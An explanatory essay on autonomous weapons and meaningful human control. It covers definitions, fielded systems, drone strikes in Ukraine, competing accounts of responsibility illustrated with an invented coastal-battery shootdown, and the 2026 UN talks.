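# Human control over autonomous weapons and responsibility for accidental launch

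## How autonomous weapons work and what can go wrong

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and attack a target without further human action. The US Navy has had one at sea since 1980, a gun that shoots down missiles just before they reach a ship. Cameras and cheap computers have since given small drones a similar ability. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators attributed the deaths of three civilians to one of these drones.

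The definition above is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that binds the American military. Diplomats at the United Nations have their own characterisation, and the boundaries remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the American terms need only an update, while granting that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because a weapon that finds its own target can find the wrong one, and somebody may then have to explain whose mistake it was to a court, or to a neighbouring government with its own missiles on alert.

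In the definition of an autonomous weapon, verbs such as "selects" describe computation. A weapon selects a target when its software compares sensor data with a stored or learned description and directs the weapon at whatever matches.

### The steps of an attack

American forces divide an attack on a target that appears during an operation into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* explains. A slightly different division makes it easier to see who does what. Suppose a missile is flying at a warship. Radar detects an object, and a person or a program identifies it by comparing its speed, height and course with those of known missiles, friendly aircraft and airliners. The next step is selection, when one object out of several is chosen as the target. The remaining steps are the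 decision to attack, the firing, and an assessment of whether the target is gone or needs another shot.

In an autonomous weapon, a match with the target description determines both what to attack and whether to attack it. The human decision comes earlier, when the person activating the weapon allows it to attack anything that fits the description, within some area and for some time, without knowing which object that will be.

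Under the American directive, a weapon is only "semi-autonomous" if an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and the missile steers itself onto them. If the operator specifies a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find some, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group of targets.

The more familiar terms describe where a person stands in relation to a "loop", meaning the cycle of decisions. In 1965, an engineer reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA already sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. The three categories now in common use appear in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on these weapons. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a person *on* the loop, it selects and attacks targets while someone who can override it watches.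 With people *out of* the loop, it needs no human input.

| Step | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person, often with the machine's help | Machine; the person may check | Machine |
| Select | Person, or machine subject to the person's approval | Machine; the person may object | Machine |
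| Decide | Person gives the command | Machine goes ahead unless the person stops it | Machine, within limits people set beforehand |
| Fire | Machine, on command | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Usually a person | Machine; the person may call a halt | Machine, or nobody |

The divisions between the columns are not firm. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop the loop terms altogether. His best example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which brakes for obstacles by itself. The driver, who steers and switches the system on, is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but only on it if the loop means controlling speed and distance. DiNapoli adds that the terms set no minimum quality of human involvement and leave out the people who made decisions long before the attack. Human Rights Watch had earlier taken the quality of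 involvement into account, classing a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. The three terms remain a convenient shorthand for a person's position at the moment of attack, but they do not show whether that person could do anything useful.

### Weapons in service

The naval gun is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, which covers every step in the table. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full load lasts about twenty seconds. Sailors can supervise it, which puts them on the loop, but the missiles it targets have already passed the ship's other defences and leave little time to intervene. *Last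 line of defense*, by the gun's maker RTX, describes a newer version with control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. The same gun can therefore belong in more than one column, depending on its version and the mode the crew has chosen.

Unlike the ship-mounted Phalanx, which engages incoming threats, the Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, searches for its targets. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds an air-defence radar to dive on. The crew can launch it without knowing where the target is, and IAI advertises it as "fully autonomous". Its seeker detects and identifies radar by the frequencies it transmits. Few civilian objects emit like a military air-defence radar, but the frequency doesn't reveal who is near the antenna. IAI offers the smaller Mini Harpy with a choice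 between man-in-the-loop and fully autonomous operation, so here too the degree of human control depends on the operating mode as well as the model.

Ukraine has been the largest test of a more limited kind of autonomy. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last stretch of an attack. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, software locks onto the image, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that target recognition in combat usually works at about one kilometre, or two in good conditions. It also reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and the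 companies that build these systems, so the figures may be too favourable, but both armies have adopted the technique quickly, which suggests that the gain is real.

A person still picks the target in such an attack, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definitions. So is an interceptor that Ukraine used against a Russian attack drone over Kharkiv region, which Euromaidan Press described in *One click from operator* (2026). Ukraine's defence minister said the system automated 95 per cent of the engagement. The remaining 5 per cent included the operator's click to choose the target, so the percentage is a poor guide to who made the decision.

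CSIS found in 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, but later reports contradict this. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone manufacturer's account of a one-off test in 2024, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The manufacturer is the only source for this account, and Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

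The evidence is better for the strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for the *New York Times* that Russian operators had programmed a drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Ukrainian experts based this on the wreckage, which contained a commercial Nvidia minicomputer and unencrypted code showing which objects the software had learned to recognise. They also found no antenna, which means nobody could have piloted the drone by radio. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, adds that about six drones flew together and none transmitted a radio signal. The reporters saw debris from two similar drones, but not from the one that killed the three people, and their account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

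This may not have been an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, though the headlines suggested it was. People selected the petrol station and the software selected the propane tank to hit there, so the answer depends on which of the two counts as the target. DiNapoli's point about cruise control applies here unchanged.

### Software that advises

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a person, who then decides whether to attack. One example is the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor feeds and algorithms for American military commanders. Maven is not a weapon and cannot fire. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the lawyer Elliot Winter discusses it alongside Bullfrog, a weapon that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. The US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog in July 2026. Whether Bullfrog is autonomous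 depends on whether a person or the system pulls the trigger.

Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times in September 2026, distinguish decision support, which influences human judgement, from autonomous weapons, which exercise the targeting function themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise presents the group's work on Israel's automated digital tools in Gaza separately from its work on autonomous weapons.

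The distinction helps assign responsibility, because a person approved every attack that software only recommended. But that approval may be less meaningful because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### Ways an attack goes wrong

The American directive defines a "failure" as any loss of intended function and lists causes including human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. It calls the result an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The distinction between cause and result matters because different people may be responsible for the same civilian deaths or lost aircraft, depending on the cause.

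An accidental launch is the firing of a weapon that no authorised person decided to fire. For example, a technician might touch the wrong switch during maintenance, or a circuit might short. Investigators will want to know who left the weapon in a state where such an error or fault could fire it. In a mistaken engagement, the responsible people intended to attack something, or to leave the weapon free to attack, but would have held back if they had known what the target was. Investigators will then focus on whoever identified the target or trusted the identification.

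Either can begin with a malfunction, in which a component or program does not do what its designers intended. The makers, testers and maintenance crews may then be responsible. Either can also begin with enemy interference. Jamming blocks a signal, spoofing supplies a false one, and a decoy imitates a target. A weapon that attacks a decoy may be working exactly as designed, in which case investigators will find no broken part. The enemy is partly to blame, but a designer or commander who should have expected the deception may be too. The directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt.

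It also says that the testing is meant to minimise failure, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, since the only way to reach the lowest possible risk would be never to fire. A military that fields such a weapon has accepted in advance that the weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target.

Unlawful use needs no error at all. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places three basic duties on anyone who attacks:

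- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

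Schwarz and Dorsey stress that proportionality remains a qualitative judgement about a particular situation, however precisely a military tries to quantify it. An attack can therefore be a crime even when the weapon hits exactly what it was built to hit.

Real cases can involve more than one of these categories. According to Kramer, the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and the blast killed the three civilians. The collision looks like a navigation failure. But people had sent the drone to a petrol station, which is a civilian object unless it serves some military purpose, and had trained its software to look for propane tanks. That choice of target would be just as open to challenge if the drone had flown correctly.

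### The coastal battery

We can compare the different tests of responsibility using one invented case. Two neighbouring states, Halvia and Torrin, are in a crisis over a strait, but they are at peace and neither has fired a shot. Colonel Renn commands a Halvian missile battery on the coast and has received warnings of a surprise air attack. Renn orders the battery into automatic mode, in which the software launches missiles at anything it classes as an attacker unless the operator presses a stop control. A private company, Veldmark, designed and built the battery, including its software.

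Sergeant Aro is at the console that night. A Torrin patrol aircraft with nine people on board, still outside Halvian airspace, descends below the clouds to look at a ship and then turns towards the coast. The software classes it as hostile. Aro has twenty seconds to stop the launch and does not press the control. The missile destroys the aircraft and kills everyone on board.

No part was broken, no enemy had tampered with the system, and nobody in Halvia wanted to shoot down a patrol aircraft. Aro was on the loop, and the closest American category for the system is an operator-supervised weapon for defending a fixed installation. The case leaves open what Renn knew about the software's record with aircraft of this kind, what Veldmark had told the Halvian government, and how well Halvia had trained Aro, because some of the tests depend on those facts. The two states were at peace, so it is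 also debatable whether IHL governs the shot.

The shooting was a mistaken engagement. Whether it was also an accidental launch depends on whether Renn's order to use automatic mode was itself a decision to fire.

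## What human control consists of

Colonel Renn's order left the coastal battery free to fire, but nobody decided to fire at the patrol aircraft. Whether people controlled that shot depends on what control requires. The requirement is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand a weapon's attacks well enough, and have enough power over them, to answer for the results. Few object to this broad idea, but people disagree about who must understand what, and about whether that person must be able to stop a particular attack or only to decide where and when the weapon may attack.

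### Article 36 and individual attacks

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns to limit the harm weapons do. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence had published guidance on unmanned aircraft. Its authors described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. They then remarked that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the evidence of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles of IHL. Ministers, meanwhile, were assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called on the government to clear up the contradiction by committing itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group listed three requirements:

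- Information: the operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the attack.
- Action: a person must do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

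So an attack must not begin until the people responsible know about the particular target and one of them acts. A single attack may include several objects, but Article 36 considers control no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new judgment about the target and its surroundings.

Article 36 added that setting a mission's parameters was clearly not enough for human control, since nobody imagines a weapon that operates without any. According to UK Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the record of a debate two months later, a minister offered little more than that, saying that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters. Article 36 was less definite about these defensive systems, which include ship-mounted guns like the Phalanx. It reported the argument that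 they are lawful because the operator understands the sensor and controls where or for how long it works, and complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on choosing those limits.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude a token human presence. Control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer", as Article 36 (2015) put it in a briefing for members of Parliament.

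As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people often shortened it to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, and over individual attacks as possible meanings of the shorter phrase. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 paper from Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, people have to settle what such control is before they can tell whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

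### Controlling an attack and controlling its conditions

A Ukrainian pilot who marks a vehicle on the screen before the drone's software takes over controls an individual attack. The pilot has seen the target, and the drone will not attack unless the pilot acts. The crew that launches a Harpy controls only the conditions for an attack, namely the area and the kind of radar.

Approving each target and setting conditions in advance differ most when something unexpected happens. A person who approves each target can notice a red cross on a truck's roof even if nobody had thought about ambulances, while a person who only sets conditions has to think of ambulances beforehand and choose an area or type of target that excludes them. Setting conditions can therefore prevent only mistakes that somebody foresaw. But it doesn't rely on anyone being alert and quick at the moment of attack, which is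 difficult for a supervisor.

Sergeant Aro, who could veto the launch but did not have to approve it, was between the two. Article 36's second requirement rules out this arrangement if "starting the attack" means firing at a particular target, but allows it if the phrase means switching on automatic mode.

### Horowitz and Scharre's informed decision

Article 36 began with a principle and asked which weapons satisfied it, whereas *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) examined how much control people had over weapons already in use without much controversy. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to launch a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target, and another computer guides the missile. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles,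 rockets or planes under human supervision. People write the rules for using these systems, switch them on and watch them, but do not press a button for each target.

Horowitz and Scharre considered all of this to be meaningful control. For contrast, they described a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, so a human being has taken a positive action every time, yet the person knows nothing about what the weapon is hitting. They concluded that control has three components:

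- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

Each person needs to know only what is relevant to their own decision when they make it. A pilot who bombs a target that other people chose can rely on their work, and those people are responsible for the choice, although Horowitz and Scharre add that relying on others does not excuse blind trust. People must have the power to decide whether to use the weapon, but they don't need to be able to recall it. A trained crew can control a missile that nobody can recall, because they understand how it will behave after launch.

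The two authors left open whether human control is a new legal requirement or only a way to make sure people follow existing law. If a weapon can already meet the rules on distinction and proportionality, a further requirement needs a separate justification. They found three possible justifications in the debate: nobody might be accountable when the weapon fails, people might lose moral responsibility for killing, and a weapon that is lawful when it works might attack many wrong targets when it fails. The last concern explains why they included design, testing and training in human control, though these have little to do with the person at the console.

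Basing the standard for human control on current practice has an obvious weakness, because current practice will then meet the standard. If an army has grown careless about its air defences, only the words "informed" and "enough" in the standard give grounds for correcting it.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers debated control long before anyone applied the idea to weapons, mostly to decide when a person is responsible for an action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), distinguished the ability to do otherwise from what they called guidance control. Suppose a learner steers a dual-control car to the right, and the instructor would have steered it right if the learner had tried anything else. The learner could not have made the car go left, but still guided it to the right and can be responsible for that.

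Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, must respond to reasons. It must enable the person to recognise a sensible pattern of reasons for acting differently and, in at least some circumstances, to act on them. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning they accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for its results. A drunk driver may fail the first condition when they crash, but Fischer and Ravizza would then trace the driver's responsibility back to the earlier, sober decision to drink.

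*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) adapts this account to systems made up of people and machines. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

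This person may be an engineer, or a commander who is asleep when the weapon fires, but must already have the necessary understanding when the weapon goes into use. The account is unusual in that the power to control a weapon doesn't require anyone to be operating it when it fires. A system is under human control in this sense if it is built and operated so that it would act differently if there were good reason to. For example, a weapon that holds fire when an ambulance stops beside its target is tracking a reason that its commander cares about. If it fires anyway, it is not tracking that reason, even if many people are watching.

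A supervisor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control, which explains why the account appeals to people who design self-driving cars as well as those who study weapons. But the account is hard to apply. The engineers of an air-defence battery may care most about never missing a missile, while the commander also wants to avoid an international incident, and the condition does not specify whose reasons count when they conflict. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in the existing formulations and tried to resolve it so that designers could use them. Investigators also cannot easily verify that a system would have behaved differently in other circumstances, since they see only what it did.

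### The ICRC's limits

People must judge whether each attack is lawful, but whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), starts from this legal difficulty.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the person must assess every strike that could follow, whatever might trigger it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for any change in circumstances that they could reasonably foresee.

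Nobody can make that assessment for a weapon that might meet anything anywhere. A battery that is active for ten minutes over a closed stretch of sea may detect two or three objects, and a commander can think about each of them. If the battery stays on for a week over a busy strait, it may detect hundreds. The ICRC concludes that users can meet their legal duties only under strict limits, and it wants a treaty to impose them:

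- Targets: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and never people.
- Duration, area and scale: a bounded period and place, and a bounded number of strikes.
- Situation: only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: people must be able to watch the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. Where this is impossible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

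The rule about targets is based on how quickly an object's status can change. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that searches for the sonar signature and shape of a particular enemy submarine. But a weapon that searches for utility trucks carrying soldiers may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A truck that carried soldiers in the morning may also be a civilian vehicle by the afternoon.

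The ICRC sets a higher standard for the user's knowledge than Horowitz and Scharre do. It says that whoever activates the weapon must understand how its sensors work, what description it matches targets against, and how darkness, bad weather, malfunctions or enemy deception could affect it. The ICRC considers using a weapon without that understanding "tantamount to blind firing". It would therefore ban any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It thinks the ban would probably cover weapons whose software keeps learning after activation.

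Users control an autonomous weapon by setting limits before activating it and by stopping it afterwards. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, proposed controls on the weapon, the environment in which it is used and how people interact with it. According to the ICRC (2022), limits on duration, area and scale are partly meant to enable "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". In other words, the ICRC wants people to control the conditions of use so tightly that they come close to controlling each attack.

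Article 36 has come closer to this position since 2013. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, its comments on a draft under discussion at the UN, the group counted limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the core elements of effective rules. It also asked for a clear requirement that users adequately understand a weapon and its potential effects where they use it.

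The ICRC's approach has a practical advantage over the others, because an inspector can check limits on area or time before anything goes wrong. The limits are also realistic. The ICRC observes that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision. But it also observes that they are loosening these constraints, and a ban on targeting people would rule out a use that some armies want.

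### The critics and the replies

Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, favours a requirement of meaningful human control but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement, and proposes a three-factor test to refine it. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) blames the phrase "meaningful human control" for much of the deadlock in more than twelve years of talks. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier has already exercised some of the control. He also considers the standard too passive, because an army can satisfy it by installing a kill switch that nobody ever touches.

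Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) see some use in the vagueness of "meaningful human control", which allowed diplomats to discuss what people must do without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins. They accept that the phrase is a placeholder that somebody has to fill. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they try to fill it by working out what the main objections to autonomous weapons, on grounds of IHL, responsibility and human dignity, would require of the people who share control with a machine. Their answer is fair up to a point, since commanders and courts use "proportionality", which is also vague. But commanders and courts roughly agree on what kind of comparison proportionality calls for, while people who use "meaningful human control" may not even agree on whether they are talking about attacks or weapons.

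Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", meaning that the user is present, undistracted and exercising deliberate judgement. This standard would help investigators assess how carefully an operator behaved, but it would be less useful as a test of the weapon, because even a fully attentive operator may lack the time or information to act. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. If so, the standard would seem to exclude the guns that ships have carried for decades as a last defence.

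Horowitz and Scharre raised a similar objection in 2015 against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that supports a ban. The committee's minimum standards required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. They argued that because nearly every weapon in history would fail this definition, it cannot be used to explain what is new about autonomous weapons.

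They are right about the committee's wording, but the catapult is a poor comparison for other purposes. A catapult's crew choose where and when to throw the stone, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact place or time of a strike. The ICRC argues that this creates problems that other weapons create to a lesser degree or not at all. Long use also does not prove that a weapon is acceptable. The ICRC classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since the victim sets them off without any further human act, and armies used them for generations before most states banned the anti-personnel kind in 1997.

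The third criticism is that human control matters but most people are mistaken about where it is exercised. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements made throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and decide what appears on the operator's screen. Commanders choose where to use the weapon, against what and for how long, and they oversee training and maintenance. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it when necessary, but they may be tired, overloaded or too slow, and in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved. Unrepresentative training data could cause the weapon to misidentify targets systematically, and an operator with a stop button would struggle to compensate for that. Germany and France have taken up part of this idea. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle,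 Variation in Practice* (2026) reports that both place human control in a weapon's design as well as its use.

This seems correct as a description, and it is compatible with tracing, which can lead back to a designer. It becomes a problem if a government treats good judgement during design as a substitute for judgement about a particular attack. An engineer cannot know which aircraft will be over a strait on a given night three years later. The ICRC points out that the law addresses some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also points out that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because there is a duty to call off an unlawful attack. Spreading control among many people may also create a responsibility gap, because each of them may have too little control to answer for the result.

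### The coastal battery under each account

The accounts disagree most clearly if we fill in some facts that the coastal case left open. In one version, Renn has read the test reports and knows that the software sometimes classes a descending patrol aircraft as an attacker. Aro's console shows only a symbol and the word "hostile", and twenty seconds is too short to find out more. In the other version, Renn has never seen a test report, but Aro learned in training that the software makes this mistake and has a camera that would show within five seconds what kind of aircraft is approaching.

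| Account | Renn understands the system, but nobody can stop it in time | Renn does not understand it, but Aro can stop it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | No control: nobody acted to start this particular attack | No control: a veto is not a positive act |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably controlled, by Renn's informed decision | Divided: Aro had enough information, Renn did not |
| Tracking and tracing | No control: the shot traces to Renn, but the system could not respond to the fact that the aircraft was not attacking | Probably controlled, through Aro |
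| ICRC | Inadequate: no timely intervention, and no suitable limits | Inadequate: Renn could not assess the possible strikes |

When Renn understands the system, Horowitz and Scharre's conditions point to control because Renn knew the danger and could have left the battery in manual mode. Renn therefore controlled whether to take the risk and must answer for taking it knowingly. Their third condition might still change the verdict if Halvia had presented Aro's stop control as the safeguard when it was useless in practice. Tracking gives the opposite answer because it concerns what could happen after activation. Neither the software nor Aro could then respond to the one fact that should have prevented the launch, so nobody controlled which aircraft the battery would shoot down.

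The camera enabled the weapon and its operator, together, to respond to that fact. They still had that ability even though Aro failed to press the control, just as a driver who ignores a red light is still in control of the car. Under tracking and tracing, people may therefore be in control of a disaster that none of them wanted.

Under the lifecycle view in Just Security, investigators would go to Veldmark to ask who designed a display without a camera picture, and to Halvia's defence ministry to ask why a colonel had no test reports. These questions are useful, but they do not lead to a verdict by themselves, because the answers would still have to be measured against some standard of how much judgement is enough.

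The ICRC wrote its limits for armed conflict, so they serve here only as a test of control. They do suggest a precaution that would have worked in both versions. If Renn had confined automatic mode to objects inside Halvian airspace, the battery would not have fired on the patrol aircraft, which was outside it, whatever Aro did. How much that limit would weaken the defence depends on the speed of the incoming missile. A state's airspace extends up to twelve nautical miles from its coast, about 22 kilometres. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers that distance in roughly a minute and a half, which may leave the battery time to respond. One flying at 1,000 metres a second covers it in 22 seconds, and Renn would have had good reason to want the battery to fire before the missile entered Halvian airspace.

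## Human control in international talks and national rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a description of these weapons. They also agreed that people must exercise "control and human judgment" for the weapons to be used lawfully. They did not agree on how much control is enough, and the text they adopted is not binding.

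The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols deals with a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 they instructed a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draw up "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The group met for 30 days over the next three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and kept revising a single document that delegates called the "rolling text".

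The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) contains wording on which the delegates had provisionally reached consensus. They changed much of this wording before adopting their final report on 4 September 2026.

### Which weapons the text covers

In December, delegates described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Paragraph 25 of the final report refers instead to weapons and components "operating together" and adds that the engagement results in loss of life.

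In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is looser. It might include a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, even if the battery can fire without that data, whereas the old phrase left such a station out. In den Bosch assured delegates that the two phrases mean the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another computer may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, in combinations that change with the circumstances, so nobody could list the parts of the weapon in advance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group takes its name, obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. A government might therefore have to review a radar merely because it could pass data to an autonomous weapon.

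The Chair read the words "loss of life" more broadly than they seem to suggest. According to a United Nations transcript, he put on record hours before the adoption that "is capable of" applies to everything that follows it. A weapon that can kill therefore counts even if its crew uses it only to destroy an empty truck, whatever its designers intended. Taken literally, this reading would include a Mini Harpy whose operator approves every target, because the same aircraft can also attack by itself.

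In the December draft, a weapon still counted as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. The final report adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch, the Chair, said this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members, it is still autonomous. The American directive makes the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

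On this reading, the description covers a Harpy and the Halvian coastal battery, which had only a general description of an attacker. It probably doesn't cover a Ukrainian drone whose pilot marks a vehicle on the screen.

### What changed on control and responsibility

Human Rights Watch (2026) published an account of the changes three days after the adoption. Delegates discussed the changes that same week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, the CCW's periodic stocktaking. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is the transcript of that meeting. The comparison below draws on these two sources and the Chair's explanations.

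| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | None that are significant without human intervention | No such limit, according to France |
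| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant modifications | Left for later talks |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if nobody could use the weapon lawfully | Deleted |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people; training, clear interfaces and investigation of incidents | Provisions on responsibility remain; France wants more work on putting them into practice |

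The new word order in the first row is a small change, but it could affect whether the control must be human. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked negotiators to attach "human" to both nouns, presumably because "control" alone could include control by software. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

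The phrase "directly or indirectly" in Italy's summary matters more, because indirect control presumably includes a commander setting limits and then letting the weapon operate on its own. If so, governments have not chosen between control over individual attacks and control over the conditions of attack. Colonel Renn could argue that ordering the battery into automatic mode was a form of control.

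The December draft would have given Renn more specific guidance. Its list of measures closely resembles the limits on targets, duration, area, number of engagements and deactivation that the ICRC wants in a treaty, but it does not include an explicit ban on targeting people. Panama regretted that the final report had lost some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

Limits on a weapon's power to modify its mission parameters seem to have been dropped from the text very late. On the last day, Turkey was still putting on record its reading of paragraph 36(d), that a weapon may navigate and protect itself within mission parameters a person has authorised. A week later, France listed the limits on modifying those parameters among the missing elements.

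The narrower legal scope could matter a great deal after a mistaken attack between states at peace, such as Halvia's, because IHL may not apply. The December wording covered human rights law, which also protects life in peacetime. In den Bosch's summary of the final report was slightly broader than Human Rights Watch's, because he referred to international law "applicable in armed conflict", but that wording would not help Torrin either.

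The Chair also made deletions, in addition to those that came from the United States and Russia. On 3 September he removed the clause on manufacture and transfer. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that he told delegates some of them could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that negotiators could return to the matter if they ever drafted an instrument. He also shortened one of the last paragraphs so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs, probably by cutting the clause that obliged states to have effective mechanisms for investigating incidents.

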